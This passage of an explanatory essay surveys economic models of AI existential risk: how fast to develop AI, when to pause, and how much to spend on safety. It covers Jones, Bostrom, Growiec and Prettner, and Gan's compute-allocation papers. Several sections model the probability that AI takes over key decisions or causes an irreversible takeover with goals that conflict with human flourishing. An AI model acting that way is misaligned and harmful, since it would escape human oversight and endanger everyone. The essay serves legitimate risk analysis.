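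Technological development can lower this risk by producing solutions, such as better vaccines. It also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety because they value a year of life more relative to consumption. In Jones's ratio with γ at 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption to 13. Risk may therefore rise while a society is powerful but still fairly poor and then fall as it spends more on protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar rise and fall for income inequality.

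Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast this with a view they associate with Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Toby Ord. On that view, progress has made extinction more likely, and humanity is living through a unique "time of perils" that will end in either lasting safety or destruction. Even if that view is right, people might do better to get through the dangerous period quickly than to slow down.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard of this period adds up to 0.2 at today's pace of development. At twice the pace the period is half as long, so the hazard is 0.1. Suppose also that rapid change adds a further hazard because people have less time to check each advance, and that this hazard is 0.05 at today's pace and grows in proportion to speed. The total is then 0.25 at today's pace, 0.20 at twice the pace and 0.25 again at four times the pace. The safest speed is twice today's, and up to that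 speed, faster development brings both more consumption and less risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar conclusion more generally, finding that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the main condition most clearly in the December 2024 version. They describe the acceleration as sector-neutral, meaning that protective technologies have to speed up along with dangerous ones. They allow that acceleration can still raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough, or if acceleration itself contributes enough to the danger.

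Speeding up AI alone is not sector-neutral. In the earlier example, a dangerous technology arrives in five years and the defence against it arrives in six. Doubling the speed of both shortens the year of exposure to six months, but doubling the speed of only the dangerous one lengthens it to three and a half years. AI is unusual in that it could speed up research in nearly every field, including vaccines and AI safety, so faster AI might also bring some of the defences forward. But a stronger model can't help build defences until it exists, and by then the danger of creating it has already arrived.

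The wealth effect may also be too slow. At 2 percent growth, consumption takes 35 years to double, and even at 10 percent it takes 7. If the most dangerous advances in AI are only a few years away, people will face them with roughly the incomes and willingness to pay for safety that they have now. The effect also depends on governments spending the new wealth on protection, and they have a reason to free-ride on one another instead.

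The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* uses the model to argue for faster AI development. The model would support that argument if faster development lowered other risks, or sped up AI safeguards, by enough to offset the danger it adds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a much stronger case against a general halt to technology than for racing ahead with AI.

### Counting only the people alive today

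Ageing and disease also make it dangerous to halt AI development, at least for people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only their interests and compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He answers the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Import AI, 2026, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark).

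The arithmetic extends Jones's result on mortality. Someone with 40 years left to live, who would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well, gains life expectancy even at a 97 percent risk of death. Bostrom's more elaborate models still suggest that high probabilities of catastrophe are often acceptable after allowing for safety progress over time, discounting, better quality of life and a declining value of additional years. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people makes the best date for developing superintelligence earlier still.

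Under many of the assumptions Bostrom considers, the best plan is to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in his abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduces.

A rough calculation shows how much such a pause must reduce risk to be worthwhile. If about 1 percent of people die each year from ordinary causes, a year's delay deprives that 1 percent of their chance of a much longer life. With a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 19.2 percent. That reduction is easy to achieve if researchers can study the finished system during the pause, but much harder if the system is still years from being built. So a pause near the end of development could reduce risk more than one of the same length at the beginning,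 provided that developers can recognise the right moment and stop.

The conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future generations, to whom a delay of a few decades would matter far less than extinction. In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse the goal of minimising existential risk, but left it out to avoid making the paper longer. He advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers and says that judging the best timeline overall would require considering other factors.

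Counting only expected years of life is questionable even for people alive today. It would justify killing 97 percent of them for certain if the remaining 3 percent could then live for 1,400 years, which very few people would accept. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to arguments for accelerating AI in present circumstances and calls the position abhorrent. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65.

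The planner in these models chooses a speed or a stopping point, but not the amount of safety research. Jones keeps the risk constant, though he notes that investment in safety might lower it and that waiting for this could be worthwhile. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people become better informed simply as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a harmful technology can become safe while people wait, but they take the rate at which this happens as given. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's society does pay for safety, but its wealth determines how much. Bostrom allows for safety progress during a delay. A year in which thousands of researchers work on safety with plenty of compute will achieve more than a year in which hardly anyone does, so the best length for his pause depends on a safety budget set outside his model.

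## How much to spend on safety when development is taken as given

In his 2025 paper on the safety budget, Jones assumes that humanity faces a single risk of extinction, about ten years from now. Until then, people can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. At the best budget, the last dollar they give up buys a dollar's worth of safety, so finding that budget requires putting a dollar value on safety.

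### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect to save one life. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is not what a particular person would pay to escape certain death, which might be everything they have.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes how government agencies estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers ask people how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

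Jones uses $10 million as the value of a statistical life. At that value, an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. This is why his estimates of how much to spend on safety are so large. Applying the value to a 1 percent risk also goes beyond the evidence, because agencies usually study changes in risk of about 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of that size. His model partly allows for this, since each additional dollar people give up is a greater loss to them than the last.

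### Three factors

In the model, a household with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. It chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u is the wellbeing from consumption now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the wellbeing from the rest of life if humanity survives, and β discounts V because it comes later. One more dollar of safety spending costs u′(c) in wellbeing and lowers the probability of extinction by −δ′(x). The household should stop when

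u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption.

Jones first tries deliberately low numbers, with η at 0.01 and the risk at 1 percent over two decades. A life valued at $10 million equals about 180 years of an average American's consumption. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the best budget is about 1.8 percent of GDP, or roughly $550 billion a year for the United States. With an η of 0.01, risk responds very weakly to spending, and doubling the budget would lower it only from 1 percent to about 0.993 percent.

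Jones calls this response plausible but has no measurement of it. The formula also holds only at the optimal budget, so η has to describe the effect of extra money when the country already spends 1.8 percent of GDP on AI safety. That effect may be much smaller than it is in a small field.

### The full model

Jones then assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk, and that each additional dollar removes the same fraction of the removable risk that remains. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent without any spending, and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, reducing the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, according to Jones's slides from August 2025.

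Even with such expensive safety, the model gives a best budget of 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
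| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share of GDP to spend on safety can fall as spending becomes more effective. This happens when spending a year's GDP would remove four fifths of the removable risk, because less spending is then needed to remove most of it.

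Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the risk ranging from 0 to 2 percent. The best safety budget in this model averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, so it rarely fell in between. When Jones let the risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs in which the best budget was zero fell to 13 percent.

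These numbers come from the March 2025 version and match those in the January 2025 draft wherever both report them. But Jones weakened his wording between the two, from saying that investing at least 1 percent of GDP "is optimal" in most scenarios to saying only that it "can be justified".

### When spending nothing is right

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones derives a simple approximate test. Multiply three numbers:

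- the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline);
- the number of years of spending (10);
- what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, in years of GDP (0.6).

If the product is below 1, the best budget is zero. The product is 3 in the baseline. If spending were five times less effective, or if only a tenth of the risk were removable instead of half, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

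The optimal safety budget in Jones's model jumps from nothing to a great deal, partly because of how the model assumes risk falls with spending. The first billion dollars reduces risk hardly more than the hundredth billion does, so if spending a lot is wasteful, spending a little is too. Real research fields usually have a few cheap and promising projects, so a budget of zero in the model is a weak argument for cutting the small amount that society spends now.

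### Counting the cost in every year

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check, because the safety spending would cost about four times what its benefit is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. Jones values the life that people would have left after those ten years at about 120 years of consumption, and in the model consumption without safety spending equals GDP. The reduction in risk is therefore worth 0.0033 × 120, or about 0.4 years of GDP.

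Jones's own estimate of what people would pay supports the same conclusion. They would give up 60 percent of one year's GDP, or 6 percent a year for ten years, to eliminate all the removable risk. Yet in the baseline they pay 15.8 percent a year to eliminate two thirds of it.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, but the household's lost consumption enters the equation only once for the ten-year period, even though the household pays every year. In his introduction, Jones instead spreads a sum of more than a year's GDP over 10 to 20 years, which gives 5 to 10 percent of GDP a year before accounting for how well the spending works.

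Counting the cost in every year removes the factor of 10 from the test for spending nothing, so the product falls from 3 to 0.3 and the best budget in the baseline is zero. With the other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, one of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers, the best budget is about 8 percent of GDP. Spending nothing would also be best in many more of the simulated runs. If people pay for ten years, the short formula gives 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or about $56 billion, instead of 1.8 percent.

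So the case for a very large budget depends much more on a high risk or on effective spending than Jones's results suggest. His more modest proposal of $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP, is easier to defend, and he calls it straightforward to justify on the August slides. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, spending $1 trillion over ten years would pay for itself by lowering the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent.

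### Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones also cites the pandemic, when Americans "spent" about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that society would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

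That 4 percent was lost output, not a research budget. Americans worked, travelled and shopped less, partly by choice and partly because of lockdowns. In accident law terms, they reduced their level of activity. The closest equivalent for AI is slower development, so the pandemic is at least as good an argument for slowing down as for funding more safety research.

The comparison still shows that people will give up a good deal of income to stay alive. It doesn't show that spending on AI research would keep them alive, because staying at home is a different method with a different effect. We also can't tell from the two percentages how well staying at home worked. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, just under 0.4 percent of the population, so the mortality figure is close to the share who died despite the precautions. A proper measure would compare the lost output with the deaths that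 staying at home prevented.

On his slides, Jones lists "Slow down and invest in safety research?" among possible ways to reduce the risk. If slower development counts as part of the budget, comparing the whole budget with today's research spending is misleading. The model would also need to change, because slower development would reduce future income and postpone the danger, and Jones holds both income and the timing of the danger fixed.

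In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's main conclusion but doubts that the pandemic is a good guide to what countries will pay for AI safety. People who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Preventing human extinction protects every country, so countries can free-ride on whoever pays for it.

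Chevalier proposes asteroid defence as a closer match. The United States has spent perhaps $3 billion on it, on a generous estimate. She guesses that this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That is about 4,000 expected lives saved at $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value per life Jones would use. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend hardly anything.

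Low spending on asteroids doesn't prove that people place a low value on survival. In a 2023 survey, 60 percent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority. Chevalier suggests that voters may find it hard to judge small probabilities, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Either way, her estimate is evidence about what governments are likely to do, while Jones asks what they should do.

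### An ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley reach a conclusion similar to Jones's with the method US agencies use for road safety. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

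Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of humanity. The package therefore saves 0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million American lives, or about 180,000. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value of $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the benefit is $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of it goes to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on future generations.

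Only a small part of this package, up to $10 billion over the decade, is for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest is for defence against pandemics. With the same cautious values, the AI portion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.0015 percentage points. That is an easy standard to meet, but 1 percent of US GDP over the same period would be about 300 times as much money. Someone could therefore accept all of Shulman and Thornley's reasoning and still reject a budget as large as the one Jones has in mind.

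Shulman and Thornley also consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### How much safety does money buy?

Jones assumes a much higher cost of reducing risk than Shulman and Thornley do. In Jones's baseline, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs about a third of a year's GDP, or $10 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to achieve at least the same reduction, although theirs covers three kinds of catastrophe. The two figures differ by a factor of 25, and neither is based on a measurement.

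A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) asks how much risk reduction each dollar buys, and adds that many people who try to reduce the risk from AI accuse others in the field of increasing it. Jones's equations don't allow for safety spending that increases the risk, because in them more spending always lowers it.

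NASA tested its method for deflecting asteroids in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a harmless one and changed its path. Safety researchers can test whether a technique stops a particular model from lying, but nobody can observe the probability of extinction before and after a research programme. Lashkari makes a similar point about the budget in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, his comments on the paper at a 2025 conference. He says the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of.

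The field may also be too small to spend that much. One percent of US GDP is about $310 billion a year. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing power, that would pay for 310,000 people, who would need training. Lashkari estimates that all investment in AI came to about 1 percent of US GDP, so Jones's minimum would have equaled the whole industry's investment at that time. Buying chips takes less time than training experienced researchers, but chips are already scarce.

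A budget of $310 billion a year for ten years would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worth its cost to Americans. Under Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, it would lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. A government that started with a few billion dollars a year would need a far smaller reduction to break even, and could learn from the results before deciding whether to spend more.

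### What society spends now

In an interview with Gilson in January 2026, Jones said the right amount to spend on safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He did not estimate current spending, and any estimate depends heavily on what counts as safety work.

Anthropic's published numbers allow a rough estimate of what one lab spends on safety. The company reported a 6 percent share for safety work in one week, and it spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If that share applied to all of this spending, safety research used about $350 million of compute in six months, or $700 million a year. This estimate leaves out salaries and relies heavily on one self-reported week.

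Government research grants are much smaller. According to Shulman and Thornley, the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research in 2023. Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that Congress and the president were reducing spending on AI risk in the 2026 budgets while continuing to fund asteroid defence.

A full count would add other labs, other governments and private donors. Even if these together spent ten times as much as the estimate for Anthropic, the total would be under $8 billion a year, or about 0.025 percent of US GDP. For comparison, Lashkari puts US spending on limiting climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent, apparently of GDP.

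The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as safety spending. If the target is 1 percent of US GDP, a shortfall of more than a factor of 1,000 would mean society spends less than $310 million a year on safety. The estimate for Anthropic alone is more than twice that, so the shortfall could be that large only if most of the labs' own compute is excluded.

### When no budget makes AI safe enough

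Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that society invests far too little in AI safety. They consider AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people do, and split the probability of doom into four parts. Let p₁ be the probability that such AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over the most important decisions, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ that goals which start out well go wrong later and the AI fails to correct them. Then

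p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the probability of doom is about 19 percent. If safety research halves p₃, the probability of doom falls only to about 16 percent, because an AI that starts with good goals can still go wrong. Halving p₄ as well lowers it to 11 percent. Jones models a single danger at a single date, so he leaves out the work of keeping an AI safe after it has taken over.

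Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would pay a large amount to reduce the probability of doom to zero, even when that probability is low. This amount is an upper limit on a sensible budget. Someone who would pay $10,000 for a cure could still be right to refuse a $500 treatment that probably doesn't work. Growiec and Prettner's claim of underinvestment, like Jones's, therefore requires evidence of how effective safety spending is, and that evidence is missing.

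They also find that if nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop this kind of AI at all. This is because wellbeing has a ceiling, which also limits the acceptable risk in Jones's 2024 model. The result reverses only if wellbeing can rise without limit. In their model, people gain from AI through higher consumption. If AI also lengthened lives, the planner might accept more risk, as the planner in Jones's model does.

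In Jones's baseline, spending can remove at most half of the extinction risk, so even an unlimited budget would leave a risk of 0.5 percent. A planner like Growiec and Prettner's might refuse to develop AI at that level of risk. Jones's household can't refuse, because in his model AI arrives whatever the household decides.

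## What slowing down achieves depends on the safety work done meanwhile

In the models so far, one lever is a choice and the other is more or less fixed. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts both into one model, in which a single lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. He presents it in two working papers from November 2026, neither of them peer-reviewed. He used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and reports that he checked the output himself.

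Several of the main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain. They include the 18-month path to AI that outperforms top experts and the 75 percent risk of catastrophe, here an irreversible AI takeover, if developers move at full speed. The group suggests that regulation based on outside risk assessments might lower the risk to around 40 percent. Gan adds his own assumptions about most other things, including how danger rises with capability. The percentages below therefore show what follows from these judgments and assumptions, and are not estimates of the real risk.

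### How delay turns into safety

In the hazard formula introduced earlier, (h + k × pace) × e^(−S), safety knowledge S scales down both the state hazard h and the step hazard k. S starts at zero when AI automates software engineering. Each month of work then adds

0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%))

With 5 percent of compute in safety research, the bracket equals 1. A month of work then cuts all later hazard by about 8 percent, and a year multiplies it by e^(−12 × 0.086), or about 0.36. A lab that put all its compute into safety would learn only 2.7 times as fast, because only half of this learning uses dedicated compute and the returns to that compute diminish.

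Slower development gives this knowledge more time to build up before the lab reaches each capability level, but it also keeps the lab at each level for longer, which adds state hazard. In the earlier example, where the lab halves capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute, Gan puts the delay at 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

What the delay achieves depends on who gets the freed compute. Working through Gan's formulas for four ways of dividing the compute gives these results:

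| Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Months to the endpoint | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 | 75% |
| 25% | 5% | 70% | 22.1 | 66% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 18 | 41% |
| 25% | 30% | 45% | 22.1 | 29% |

Slowing down and giving the compute to customers lowers the probability by 9 points. Moving the same amount of compute from customers to safety research, with no delay, lowers it by 34 points. The two measures also reinforce each other in proportional terms, because each extra month produces more knowledge when safety research has more compute. The four-month delay removes 22 percent of the cumulative hazard when safety research has 5 percent of the compute and 36 percent when it has 30 percent.

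If safety research achieved nothing, the same delay would make catastrophe more likely. Halving capability research would raise the probability from the same 75 percent at full speed to about 77 percent, regardless of who received the freed compute, because state hazard would build up for longer.

Much therefore depends on the figure of 0.086, which nobody has measured. Gan chooses it so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The cumulative hazard at full speed is 1.39. A year of safety research cuts this to 0.49, and running the first model for another year adds about 0.02. The total of 0.51 corresponds to a probability of 40 percent.

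Gan therefore assumes that a year of safety research is very productive, and the model's results are not evidence that this is true. The assumption may be too optimistic, because the AI Futures Project reached 40 percent by imagining a regulatory regime in which companies would also withdraw misaligned models from use, choose safer designs and monitor their systems closely. If those measures account for part of the improvement, research alone achieves less than Gan assumes.

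### When a month of delay is worth having

For a short delay, Gan derives a simple rule:

hazard avoided per month = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge that a month of work adds, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the model already in use. At the start, mA − w is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so a month's delay removes roughly 8 percent of the cumulative hazard ahead.

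By month 17, only 0.66 of cumulative hazard lies ahead, so another month of research removes less than 0.06, while running the current model for that month adds 0.18. The value of delay turns negative at month 15.9, or at month 16.7 if the lab moves its capability compute into safety research during the delay.

This result reflects how steeply danger rises in the scenario. At full speed, the hazard grows from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, and three quarters of the total comes in the last three months. A lab that pauses only once the danger is obvious will have little future hazard left to reduce, and it will have a very dangerous model during the pause.

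The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that time is most valuable late in the process, when going too fast is riskiest and more capable AI can help with alignment and governance. Bostrom's advice to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause is based partly on the same idea.

Gan tests this by letting the productivity of safety research triple as AI becomes more capable. It is still best to start a 12-month pause immediately. Waiting until month 9 is best only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless by the time the lab reaches the endpoint. Even then, the risk of catastrophe is 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

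This test doesn't settle the disagreement. Once AI can do safety research as well as top human experts, productivity might rise by far more than a factor of three. Gan's main scenario also assumes that all danger ends when the lab reaches the endpoint. Bostrom would pause after building the system but before fully deploying it, when Gan's scenario has no danger left for new knowledge to reduce. Late delay becomes more valuable when Gan lets danger continue past the endpoint.

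### Delay when nobody learns anything

A slowdown and a pause can have opposite effects if safety research is useless. Gan considers a limit that holds capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which delays the endpoint by a year. Without any safety progress, this limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, while a complete 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 percentage points.

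The pause lowers risk because compute keeps growing during it. Spending the year with a fairly safe early model adds only 0.03 to the cumulative hazard. When the lab resumes, it has four times as much compute, so it passes through the more dangerous levels faster than it would have and avoids 0.20 of state hazard. A pause that starts after month 12.8 instead raises the risk, because the model in use by then is already too dangerous.

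Many people would see that rapid catch-up as a danger in itself. They worry about a compute overhang, meaning computing power that builds up during a pause and lets development leap ahead when the pause ends. Gan's result holds only if the danger of each advance depends only on its size, not its speed. He acknowledges that catching up could add risk if rushed advances are more dangerous.

### Promising to limit both risk and delay

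A government that fears both an AI catastrophe and a foreign rival might want to promise that the danger in any month will stay below a ceiling and that development will not fall too far behind. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when it can keep both promises.

The AI Futures Project gives, as an example, a ceiling of 1 percent existential risk a month for each company. It concedes that this is in one sense enormously high, since US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours. Gan sets a ceiling of 4.9 percent a month on the total hazard, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. He also requires that no capability level arrive more than 12 months late. He bases this limit on the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

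Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. Each halving takes about 2.9 months with all the lab's compute, so they would need at least 17.2 months. They have 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can keep both promises, and the government would have to accept more danger or more delay. Even 57 percent may not be enough, because this calculation leaves no compute for developing the AI.

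Gan then constructs a policy that works when productivity is somewhat higher. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and makes no capability advances. It then follows its original development path one year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so the capability research that would have taken 50 percent of the pool now takes 12.5 percent. The rest goes to safety research, and none goes to customers until month 30.

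This policy, which he calls learn-then-replay, keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes. Between 57 and 69 percent, he can't say whether any policy would succeed. At 69 percent, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The true gap is wider, because the 75 percent figure assumes fully productive research. If research were half as productive, the risk at full speed would be about 94 percent.

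Customers lose all of the value of AI services in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value over five years. Compute and model quality grow so fast in the scenario that most of the five-year value comes near the end.

Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the services customers lose under the promises. If the government knew that research was as productive as Gan assumes, the lab could limit its learning period to 7.5 months. It would then give 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, and the risk would again be about 8 percent.

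Both versions rely on compute continuing to double every six months whatever the lab does. A real lab pays for chips with money from customers and from investors who expect customers. Two and a half years without sales would probably slow the growth that makes the second phase of the policy so cheap, unless a government paid for the chips.

A monthly ceiling is also a weak limit on total risk. A hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly higher than the probability at full speed. Learn-then-replay does far better because its hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

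Without a deadline, a ceiling can even make catastrophe more likely. Suppose that safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes and that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. A lab that slows down just enough to respect the ceiling then falls 52 months behind, and its probability of catastrophe ends up 20 percentage points higher than at full speed because the hazard, though lower, lasts much longer. A rule that fixes how the lab divides its compute instead makes the delay predictable, but the risk then depends on how well safety research works.

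### Taking the compute from customers or from capability research

More compute for safety research has to come from one of the other two uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares these two options by how much hazard each removes for a given loss to customers. In his main comparison, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

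If all the extra compute comes from customers, their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. For the same loss, the lab can reduce the probability to 51 percent by starting with more than a third of its compute in safety research and gradually returning to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. This works better because early safety work protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less from an early cut, when the lab has weaker models and fewer chips to offer them.

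This is the clearest case of safety investment that reduces risk without changing the pace of AI development, because it roughly halves the cumulative hazard and every capability arrives on its original date.

Moving compute from capability research to safety also delays the endpoint, by about 0.11 months, or three days, per percentage point. The delay gives all safety knowledge more time to accumulate, so a point taken from capability research removes about 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when it is finished.

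Which source is cheaper depends largely on how much of that released compute customers could use:

- If they could use all of it, their share would jump to 95 percent at the endpoint, so delay costs them a lot. Taking compute from customers removes 0.084 of hazard for each unit of services lost, compared with 0.062 for capability research.
- If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45 percent and they would lose little by waiting. Capability research then becomes the cheaper source, removing 0.111 per unit.

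The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the endpoint. It depends heavily on other assumptions, especially capability research's initial share of compute. If that initial share is above 64 percent, capability research is the better source of compute even if customers could use everything it releases, because taking a percentage point from a larger pool slows development less.

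Gan applies this to Anthropic, which spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on uses other than serving paying customers. He concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research. The evidence doesn't clearly support this, because the 73 percent also includes free users, the company's own use of its models and some safety work. Gan therefore can't rule out that capability research takes less than 64 percent.

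It also matters how the value of AI services to customers grows with compute. Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of compute and model quality, so four times as much compute is worth twice as much. If the value levels off faster, customers lose more by giving up compute, and taking it from capability research is more likely to be the smaller loss. Studies of how buyers respond to AI prices suggest that the value does level off faster, but they cover only short-run responses.

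In Gan's main scenario, choosing the wrong source raises the risk only slightly when the sacrifice is small. The best plan that also cuts capability research leaves a risk of about 50 percent instead of 51. The difference grows to 8.5 points for a lab that starts with 65 percent of its compute in capability research and whose customers can't use the released compute.

The case for slowing down is also stronger when customers make larger sacrifices. If they can lose 69 percent of their services over the period, safety research that takes compute only from them leaves a risk of 30 percent. Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk to 21 percent if customers can use all the released compute, and to 14.5 percent if they can use none of it. Safety investment can therefore achieve a lot without changing the pace of development, but only until customers have little compute left to give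 up.

### Which results survive other inputs

Both papers repeat the calculations with a slower path that takes 36 months and with lower levels of risk. In this table, productivity is a percentage of the value that Gan assumes in each case:

| | Main scenario | 36 months at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest productivity at which any policy might keep both promises | 57% | 50% | 57% |
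| Lowest productivity at which learn-then-replay keeps both | 69% | 59% | 69% |
| Five-year services lost under learn-then-replay | 13% | 43% | 13% |
| Risk with early safety work paid for by customers | 51% | 25% | 14% |

The productivity thresholds hardly change. They are the same for a full-speed risk of 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, from 4.9 percent a month in the main scenario to 1 percent when the full-speed risk is 25 percent. A government that kept the original ceiling would have a much easier target to meet. The cost to customers changes far more. It more than triples in the slower scenario because they receive nothing for the first 48 of the 60 months.

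Strict limits on capability research still raise the risk when safety research achieves nothing, though by only 1.7 points over the longer period. Gan's productivity figure rests on a judgment that a year's pause would lower the risk to 40 percent, and he also tests other values. Early safety work paid for by customers leaves a risk of 58 percent if the pause would lower the risk only to 50 percent, and 43 percent if the pause would lower it to 30 percent. The direction of these effects is therefore more reliable than their size.

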